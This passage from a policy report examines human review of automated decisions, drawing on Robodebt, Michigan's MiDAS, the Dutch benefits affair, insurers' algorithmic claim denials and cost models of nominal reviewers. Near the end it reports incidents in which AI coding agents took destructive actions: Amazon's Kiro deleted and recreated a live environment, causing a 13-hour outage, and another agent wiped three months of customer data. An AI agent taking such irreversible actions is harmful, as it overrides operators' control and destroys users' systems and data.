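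But in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. People may approve the computer's answer because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. If so, a law that bans fully automated decisions but permits partly automated ones makes the wrong distinction.

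*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research that supports the same conclusion, including work by Green and Chen in 2021 on how an algorithm's output changes the way people weigh evidence and responsibility. This can happen even when people have formal authority over the decision. Ji objects that the debate concentrates on the professional who uses the system, when it also matters whether the person affected can question and reshape the decision. A right to contest a refusal addresses that objection better than a requirement that an employee approve the refusal.

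Requiring human involvement can also do harm by making a bad tool acceptable. Under Article 22, an employee's signature may turn an unlawful automated refusal into a lawful one. If the employee has no way to spot the software's errors, the signature changes the organisation's legal position without improving the decision. Applicants may also trust the process more because a human took part.

Colorado and California define human involvement much more strictly than laws that rely on the single word "solely". A reviewer who meets their definitions has training, authority and some understanding of the output, but may still lack the evidence to find a particular mistake. Piernot and Ana Jankov explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the settings or the documents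 it consulted. Suppliers update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. The organisation that must explain a decision may be unable to reconstruct it, and its reviewer is unlikely to do better. Colorado requires developers to keep version records for three years and to tell deployers about known limitations, which should help somewhat.

A reviewer can have everything the definitions require and still make bad decisions. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would probably pass California's three-part test, yet most of them overrode the algorithm badly. California's test and Colorado's definition establish whether a human really took part, but neither requires an organisation to show that the human improved its decisions. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the chances given to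 fix violations. The required figures do not include how often reviewers changed a decision or how often they were right to do so.

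## What happened to officials who removed human checks

The laws on automated decisions impose duties on organisations, but a manager or minister chooses to take people out of a process and may have to answer for it personally. Three welfare programmes that wrongly pursued thousands of people show which officials faced consequences and for what. Australia and Michigan took staff out of most decisions, while the Netherlands kept them and so provides a useful comparison.

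### What Robodebt took away

Australians on benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and those earnings determine their payment for that fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers send to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year this way, according to the Royal Commission's overview of its report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

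The scheme that became known as Robodebt began in 2015 and was meant to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three past years. A computer sent out letters telling people to explain the mismatch online. The designers deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year:

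assumed income per fortnight = income for the period / number of fortnights in the period

Take a woman who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system would divide her A$13,000 by 26 and assume that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would seem to have received A$200 too much thirteen times over. She would owe A$2,600, plus a 10 per cent penalty that the department called a recovery fee. (Apart from the penalty rate, the figures are invented.)

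By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of everyone the online system had dealt with.

Compliance officers had sometimes used averages, but only after searching for the real figures and failing to find them. Robodebt's designers argued that averaging the income of someone who had not replied was the same in principle. In the 2015 pilot, employees applied the averages by hand, but their involvement made no difference because their job was to apply a bad method. The human check that mattered was the officers' search for evidence.

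The department could not have carried out Robodebt as planned if it had restored the human check. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) puts the department's capacity at fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, while Robodebt required about 289,000. The forecast savings of A$1.2 billion depended on automatic averaging.

### Eleven years of consequences

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

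Many news stories about false debts appeared at the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017), who investigates complaints about government, criticised the system's usability, communication and planning, but accepted that it was lawful. The scheme continued until the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. By then the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

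The government settled a class action in 2020 for what The New Daily (2024) describes as A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, although much of that sum was cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. All of this money came from the public, not from any official.

A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. Its report in July 2023 called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred individuals to several other bodies. The public service's regulator, the Australian Public Service Commission, was the first of these to publish results, in its *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). It found that twelve of the sixteen people investigated had broken the code of conduct, 97 times in all. Sanctions for those still employed ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, and one person retired before the sanction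 took effect. The regulator could not punish people who had already left. They only have to disclose the finding, if asked, when they apply for public service work in the next five years.

The commission named only the two former heads of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell had twelve breaches, including failing to ensure the department sought legal advice in 2017 and restarting income averaging that August when she knew or should have known the debts could be wrong. Her successor, Renée Leon, had thirteen, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019. *The APSC's Robodebt code of conduct inquiry*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, reports that Campbell was the only person to lose a job and criticises the whole process as too slow and unconvincing.

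The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) first declined to investigate the six people referred to it over Robodebt. Its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026, the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

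Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in February 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging, and changed the cabinet proposal to match. The commission thought a relentless superior had worn him down. It was not satisfied that he also meant to mislead the cabinet committee, since he may by then have believed the scheme was legal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response and then claiming that Human Services had changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns.

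The commission referred neither of them for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It can compel witnesses to answer its questions, but the law stops prosecutors from using those answers against them.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. As minister, Morrison had taken the proposal to cabinet, and the Royal Commission had referred him for allowing cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his department, which had certified that no legislation was needed. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission that year. Withnell's lawyers argued that he too had relied on someone, the superior who gave him his instructions, but the commission replied that Australian law has no general defence of following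 orders. It treated him differently from Morrison because it found that Withnell knew that what he was telling people was false.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee taking part. When a claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly, in this case over a quarter, and so recorded income in weeks when the person had none. Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

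In 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and began checking those it had already made. In the first 22,427 cases it checked, 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The review it completed in 2017 covered more cases and separated them by whether a person had been involved.

| How the agency found fraud | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
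| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Fraud findings that involved employees were wrong 44 per cent of the time, about half the error rate of findings made by the computer alone, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. That error rate is still indefensible, yet the employees involved attracted much less attention than the computer.

Claimants sued the agency in state court (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*). The state argued that it could not owe damages for violating its own constitution. Michigan's supreme court disagreed in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that October.

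A separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, named the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, several of her colleagues and the companies that had built the system. The officials claimed *qualified immunity*, which shields American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to end the case on that ground. It reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the officials had taken people's property without proper notice or a chance to respond, and that the right to both was well established. The court granted them immunity on the claims of unequal treatment and unreasonable seizure. No court ordered any of the officials or companies to pay damages. The state reassigned Moffett-Massey from her post in January 2017, soon after the 93 per cent figure became public.

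### The Dutch affair kept its humans

The Dutch tax service paid parents advances towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and an employee checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the employee was not told why an application scored high. The model therefore had a discriminatory influence on whom the service suspected.

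Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents had used. In the best-known case, in 2014, about 300 families lost their benefits after an investigation of one agency. The risk model had not triggered that investigation. Officials also demanded that parents repay a full year's benefits over small faults, such as a missing receipt or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. They refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment demands until 2019.

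Accounts that blame an algorithm for the affair leave out most of what happened. Employees made the harshest decisions and had full authority to decide differently, although a reviewer who sees a high score with no explanation has little basis for judging the case.

Menno Snel, the minister responsible for the tax service, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Rutte's party won the election already due that March, and he remained prime minister. Civil servants faced lighter consequences. The finance ministry reported its tax service to prosecutors in 2020, but they declined to open a criminal investigation. The Dutch data protection authority fined the service €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data.

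### Who was named, and for what

| Who | For what act | Which body | Years later | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Told another department in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging | National Anti-Corruption Commission | 11 | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no prosecution |
| Serena Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | National Anti-Corruption Commission | 9 | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no prosecution |
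| Scott Morrison | Took the misleading proposal to cabinet in 2015 | National Anti-Corruption Commission | 11 | None, cleared of corruption |
| Kathryn Campbell | Sought no legal advice and restarted averaging in 2017 | Australian Public Service Commission | 7 | Twelve breaches, no penalty available |
| Renée Leon | Misrepresented the legal position in 2019 and was slow to stop averaging | Australian Public Service Commission | 5 | Thirteen breaches, no penalty available |
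| Ten unnamed Australian officials | Careless or misleading work on the scheme | Australian Public Service Commission | 5 or more | Reprimand to demotion, if still employed |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey | Ran the agency that used MiDAS from 2013 | Michigan's government, and a federal lawsuit | 3 | Reassigned, no damages ordered |
| Mark Rutte's cabinet | Political responsibility for the benefits affair | Dutch parliament | About 7 from the 2014 case | Resigned, Rutte stayed in office |
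| Dutch tax officials | Stopped and reclaimed benefits unlawfully | Public prosecutors | About 7 from the 2014 case | No criminal investigation |

### Deceit, illegality or removing the human

One reading of these cases is that officials got into trouble for lying or breaking the law, and that nobody objected to removing the human check itself. The two corruption findings fit this reading well because both concern what one official told another. If Withnell had openly said that Robodebt would average everyone's income with no investigation, the commission would have found no deception.

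Officials could also be disciplined for carelessness without having deceived anyone. Of the 97 breaches of the code, 42 were failures of care and diligence, 38 were failures to uphold the service's values or reputation, ten concerned honesty and integrity, and seven concerned false or misleading information. One act could count as several breaches, so the number of people is a better guide. Five of the twelve officials had no breach of either of the last two kinds, including Campbell, whose breaches all concerned care or values.

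But the carelessness was mostly about whether the scheme was lawful and its debts were accurate. The Australian Public Service Commission's list of the kinds of conduct that broke the code includes preparing poor advice and failing to pass on a concern about legality, but not replacing compliance officers with a computer. Its commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, said, "No one has breached the Code because they had an idea". The finding about Campbell restarting averaging comes closest to punishing a choice about automation, but even that depended on what she should have known about the debts.

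The timing also suggests that officials were personally blamed because Robodebt was unlawful. By April 2017 it was already clear that the scheme had dropped its human checks and produced false debts. While the Ombudsman believed it was lawful, the official response was a list of improvements. All the findings against individuals came after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful. Politics could also explain the timing, because it took a change of government to set up the Royal Commission.

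In Australia, the scheme's illegality can't be fully separated from the removal of human checks. The law required the department to use each person's actual fortnightly income, which compliance officers used to find. Without them, the department had only averages. An official punished for using averages was therefore in effect also punished for removing the officers, although an equally automated scheme with accurate fortnightly pay data might have been legal. Similarly, the constitutional claim that survived in Michigan was about notice and a chance to respond, which a state could provide with very few staff.

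Officials could still automate decisions under the proposed remedies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that government publish its algorithms for experts to examine, and that a public body audit them. It did not recommend that a person approve each decision. The anti-corruption commission wanted independent legal advice before any similar measure reaches cabinet.

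Even officials who broke the law faced little legal risk unless someone could show what they knew. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the 2020 settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that little in the evidence before him showed they knew the scheme was unlawful. Most blame for a badly automated system is probably for missing what officials should have known, which is enough for public anger and sometimes for discipline, but not for a prosecution.

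### People who objected

The lawyers who gave the 2014 warning were right, but their advice had no effect on the scheme for almost five years. Two Social Services officials who had thought new legislation was necessary changed their minds within weeks. A third, Andrew Whitecross, was no longer involved when the proposal went to cabinet because his temporary promotion had ended and he had returned to his usual post. Nothing suggests that anyone moved him for objecting.

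Front-line staff also complained. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in early 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. Campbell's breaches included failing to respond properly to whistleblowers that year. De Brouwer acknowledged that junior staff had raised concerns and "were not listened to". Witnesses told the anti-corruption commission that people who worked under one senior official were too afraid to bring her bad news.

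Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on Australia's benefits tribunals for almost forty years, ruled in 2017 that averaging income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have made the question public, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's income. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that year, though there is no proof that his rulings were the reason.

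In the Netherlands, the tax service's legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote in March 2017 that the service had treated the 300 families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the public learned of it only in 2020. In December 2024 she became the junior minister in charge of compensating the victims. This was unusually visible credit for an objector, but it came more than seven years after her advice and depended on the scandal she had tried to prevent.

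The one clear effect of written objections was to make later denials harder to believe. The 2014 advice was central to the finding against Wilson, much as an AI's flag on a scan helps a patient's lawyer. Not asking for advice is a poor way for officials to avoid this risk, at least in Australia, because Campbell's failure to get legal advice was itself found to be a breach.

### The programmes nobody investigated

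All three programmes are well documented because they failed badly enough to cause an inquiry or a lawsuit. An agency that removes its human checks and still pays people correctly doesn't prompt an inquiry, so its managers don't appear in a table like the one above. The same is true when an automated system's errors are small or its victims never find out. These cases can therefore show what officials were punished for, but not how likely an official is to be punished for removing human checks.

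Cases that led to inquiries may also make lying seem more important to what happened to officials than it usually is. An official who reports errors early can correct a scheme before it becomes a scandal, so the schemes that lead to an inquiry are more likely to involve concealment. To separate the effect of concealment from the effect of removing human checks, researchers would need a list of comparable programmes chosen before their outcomes were known, with a record of what the officials disclosed and what happened to them afterwards.

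## How organisations decide whether to keep a human

Robodebt's designers dropped the compliance officers' checks because the planned savings depended on it. A private firm can drop checks for the same reason, but it may instead pay someone to approve decisions without really checking them. That person costs money and catches no errors, so the firm must have another reason to employ them, possibly to reduce its liability.

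### Three designs for the same 100,000 decisions

Suppose that an insurer's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. The firm can let the software decide alone. It can add a nominal reviewer, who confirms each decision in a few seconds at a cost of $0.30, or a real reviewer, who reads each file for $20 and halves the errors. An error costs the firm $500 in compensation, legal fees and lost customers if nobody reviewed the decision. If somebody did, it costs $300, because the reviewer absorbs some of the blame or because the firm has fewer legal duties once a human takes part. (All the figures are invented.)

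firm's cost = N × (r + e × k)

N is the number of decisions, r is the cost of reviewing one, e is the error rate and k is the cost of each error to the firm. Each error also does $3,000 of harm to the person it affects.

| | No reviewer | Nominal reviewer | Real reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $0.03m | $2.0m |
| Number of errors | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of errors to the firm | $1.0m | $0.6m | $0.3m |
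| **Total the firm pays** | **$1.0m** | **$0.63m** | **$2.3m** |
| Harm to the people affected | $6.0m | $6.0m | $3.0m |
| **Reviews plus harm** | **$6.0m** | **$6.03m** | **$5.0m** |

The last row leaves out the firm's error costs because most of them are compensation for harm already included in that row. The firm picks the nominal reviewer, which is the worst design for everyone combined. A real reviewer would be best overall but would cost the firm $1.67 million more.

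### Which assumptions matter

With two errors in every hundred decisions, the firm recovers the nominal reviewer's cost of $0.30 per decision if having a human saves $15 per error. In the example, it saves $200 per error. If having a human saved nothing, the firm would dismiss the nominal reviewer and save $30,000.

A real reviewer costs $19.70 more per decision than a nominal one and prevents one error in every hundred decisions, so each prevented error costs the firm $1,970 and saves it only $300. Greater legal protection for real review would not change the firm's choice, because real review would cost $2 million even if the remaining errors cost the firm nothing. The firm would choose the real reviewer if it had to pay the full $3,000 for every error.

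Real review is not always best for everyone, either. At $20 a file, it is worth having only if an average error does more than $2,000 of harm. If the harm is $3,000, the reviewer has to prevent at least a third of the errors. Otherwise it is better to have no reviewer. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would not meet that condition, because they made worse decisions than the algorithm did.

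The $200 saving is the least certain figure. Arnestad and colleagues found that people held a manufacturer less liable when its machine had a manual mode, which suggests that keeping a human involved can reduce what an error costs a firm. But they asked about machines and their owners, not companies and their employees. Nobody has measured the saving for an office that adds a reviewer.

### Cigna's batches

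Many American states require a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled that review, using internal records and interviews with former employees. A system called PXDX checks each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor refuses the claim without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty refusals.

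Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February.

Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Cigna added the test to the PXDX list after its staff estimated that doing so would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

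Cheap signatures made it profitable for Cigna to refuse claims that it had previously paid, so the nominal reviewer in this case did not replace a careful one. The invented example may understate what a nominal reviewer is worth to a firm, because the firm in that example makes the same decisions under all three designs.

Mistakes probably cost Cigna little, because it expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PXDX refusal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate and always won, Cigna would pay an average of $17.50 for each $350 bill it had wrongly refused. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

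Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, said it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. If he is right about nearly all the claims, careful review could cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The reporting does not establish how many refusals were wrong.

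### UnitedHealth's targets

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, involved more people in each decision. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home to recover by comparing them with six million other patients in a database. A case manager runs the algorithm, collects the medical records and recommends either paying for more days or ending payment. A physician then makes the final decision.

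That arrangement could in principle provide two real reviews, but Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that managers had set targets for staying close to the algorithm's prediction. Case managers were supposed to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so under the 2023 target ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for up to 101 days in total. If one of them stayed an extra week, the others' stays had to be shorter to meet the target.

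Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. Case managers who disagreed with the algorithm therefore had a reason not to ask for more time, and even a physician who judged each case carefully might depend on the files they assembled.

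UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or giving employees incentives to do so. It says medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's criteria. According to a naviHealth spokesperson, the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on the insurers' internal documents. While UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, was automating parts of its process for reviewing requests for care after a hospital stay, the share it refused rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. In April 2021 one of its committees approved software that shortened each review by six to ten minutes, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. In tests of another model, reviews were faster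 and more requests were refused. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

These figures do not show that automation caused the rise, but the subcommittee's staff found them troubling regardless of whether software or human discretion was responsible. In December 2022 the company also explored using AI to predict which refusals patients would successfully appeal. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to identify mistakes it could leave uncorrected at no cost to itself.

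### A lawsuit about the promised humans

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued the insurer in November 2023. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the "90 per cent error rate" often quoted from the case is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower.

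The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore more about whether those people made the decisions than about how good the decisions were.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of the performance, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, but not the algorithm's source code. The company disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has left that question for later.

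Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. They argue, among other things, that customers overpaid for insurance that promised human review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth waited too long.

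The case shows how a nominal reviewer could increase a firm's liability, since a company that openly let software decide would not have broken a promise that people would decide. In the invented example, the nominal reviewer saves the firm $370,000 a year compared with no reviewer. A 5 per cent annual chance of losing $7.4 million in a lawsuit over sham review would cancel that saving. Insurers in states that require a doctor's review can't avoid the risk by removing the doctor, though they could give the doctor more time.

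### A human can make an algorithm popular and less accurate

Even a reviewer with enough time and no target to meet may not reduce errors. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had made the two sets of estimates almost identical, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

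Students chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did correct large errors, so a reviewer who behaves this way is of little use in an emergency.

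The students had only a short profile of each person, so they had little information that the model lacked. An insurance doctor with a full medical file might do better. Still, if employees would otherwise ignore a good algorithm altogether, it may be worthwhile for a firm to let them change the output, even if some changes make it worse. The experiment did not test whether customers, who cannot adjust anything, also prefer an algorithm with a human involved.

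### Reputation after the humans have gone

Removing people can also protect a firm's reputation. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, less likely to think the motive was prejudice, and less inclined to hold the company liable. But companies got less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced inequality.

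Errors of this kind may cost the firm more with a reviewer than without one, the reverse of what the invented example assumes. If an error cost $500 with a reviewer and $300 without one, nominal review would cost the firm $1.03 million and removing the human would cost it $0.6 million. But the studies compared decisions by algorithms with decisions by humans, so they don't show how people would react to an algorithm whose output an employee had approved. Discrimination is also a special case because motive matters so much to it, whereas people can be angry at an insurer over an unpaid nursing-home bill without suspecting it of prejudice.

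Professional tennis has gone further than the challenge system that Almog and colleagues studied. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with Hawk-Eye's electronic calling. In a Centre Court match, Sonay Kartal hit a ball long on an important point, but the system didn't call it out. The umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, lost it. Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that the game had been stolen from her and wondered whether it had something to do with Kartal being British.

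Someone accidentally switched off Wimbledon's line-calling system, according to the BBC's *Why don't we trust technology in sport?*. The tournament had replaced its line judges, but about 50 people still operated the technology and could make mistakes or take the blame for them. The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said it remained confident in the system's accuracy. The club then changed the system so that nobody could switch it off manually.

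That change suggests that the design was also at fault, since one person's slip could disable the line calls without the umpire knowing. The explanation that an operator had made a mistake was true, but it largely left out whoever had allowed a single mistake to have that effect. Feng Li, a professor of information management, argues that accuracy does not make a system legitimate (article reproduced in Armstrong, 2025). Players could see a line judge's mistake and appeal against it, but Wimbledon did not seem to offer a formal challenge to the automated calls or a human override. About 80 former line judges stayed on as court assistants, with no power to make calls.

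### Explaining what an AI agent did

Companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, also have to explain failures involving both software and staff. The Decoder summarised a Financial Times report that a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

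Amazon answered in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for permission before acting unless users change that setting.

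Both accounts could be true, since someone may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have used it badly. A human engineer with the same access might not have deleted anything. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame how people set it up. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that one of Amazon's remedies was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds another human to the process.

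Calling a failure "user error" probably protects the product more than it protects the company in court, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Blaming the software can be risky too. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's opinion, not a measured result, but if jurors do react this way, companies have a reason to blame one wrong setting instead.

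A company that buys an agent from someone else has the opposite incentive. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that people online blamed Crane himself, a system owner rather than a junior employee. Two incidents can't show how often companies blame their staff, but in both the company's explanation suited its commercial interests.

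### Ordinary reasons to keep people

A firm may keep reviewers because they catch rare mistakes, but they rarely need to look at every file to do that. Suppose the insurer in the example can identify the most doubtful tenth of its decisions, and real reviewers who read only those 10,000 files prevent 500 errors. The reviews cost $0.2 million and 1,500 errors remain. Reviews plus harm total $4.7 million, less than under any of the three original designs. If each error costs the firm $300, it pays $0.65 million, almost the same as with the nominal reviewer. Even at $500 an error, it pays $0.95 million, less than with no reviewer. The result depends on the software correctly flagging its doubtful decisions.

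Organisations also need people to handle appeals. When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, an algorithm predicted that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. She stayed for nearly three months and received a bill of almost $40,000. According to Ross and Herman, a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay it in full. The right to appeal is a reason to have someone available after a refusal, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign 50 refusals in ten seconds.

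Organisations also keep a human so that people will trust the decision. The developers of an early AI tool for detecting cancer told the BBC that patients did not want to hear the diagnosis from a machine and wanted human doctors to agree with it first. A nominal reviewer could reassure patients in the same way, at least until they learned how little the reviewer did.

A careful review can also become a formality without anyone planning it. As the software improves, managers have more reason to allow less time per file, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking for one. Humana, another large insurer, had a written policy of putting "humans in the loop for purposes of decision-making" and letting clinicians use informed judgement. But the Senate subcommittee's staff warned that reviewers in the industry may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, even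 where the software is used only to approve requests.

A firm's performance measures are some evidence of why it keeps reviewers. A firm that keeps them to catch errors should want to know how many they catch. Cigna's monthly scorecards counted the PXDX cases each doctor cleared, and naviHealth's target measured how closely patients' stays matched the predicted length. Neither figure would show whether a reviewer was right. UnitedHealth says it also considers the overall quality of its clinicians' work.

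### Evidence that liability shaped a design

Cigna's case is the most direct evidence here that legal considerations affected how a firm used its reviewers. A former official who helped conceive PXDX told ProPublica that some executives thought such fast refusals "might fall into a legal gray zone". They sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who approved it. Many states required a doctor's review, so the signatures probably served at least partly to satisfy the law.

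The anonymous official's account doesn't prove that Cigna kept doctors in order to avoid blame. The official said the lawyers considered whether the system was legal, but nothing suggests that they compared what a mistake would cost with and without a doctor's signature. Muney and other former executives said the purpose was to save money. Cost is a much better documented motive than liability at UnitedHealth too, where the committee papers recorded the minutes that automation saved.

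Firms usually discuss liability with their lawyers in confidence, so they may have compared the designs even though no available document shows it. The Minnesota lawsuit may reveal more, because UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. A settlement could keep those records private, however.

Researchers could also observe what firms do when the law changes, as they soon can with California's exemption for properly reviewed decisions. If firms keep humans because of liability, businesses in California should add reviewers to the decisions the rules cover, while similar businesses in other states should not. The time reviewers get for each file would help show whether they are really reviewing the decisions or only signing them.

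## Rules that would reward good judgement about overrides

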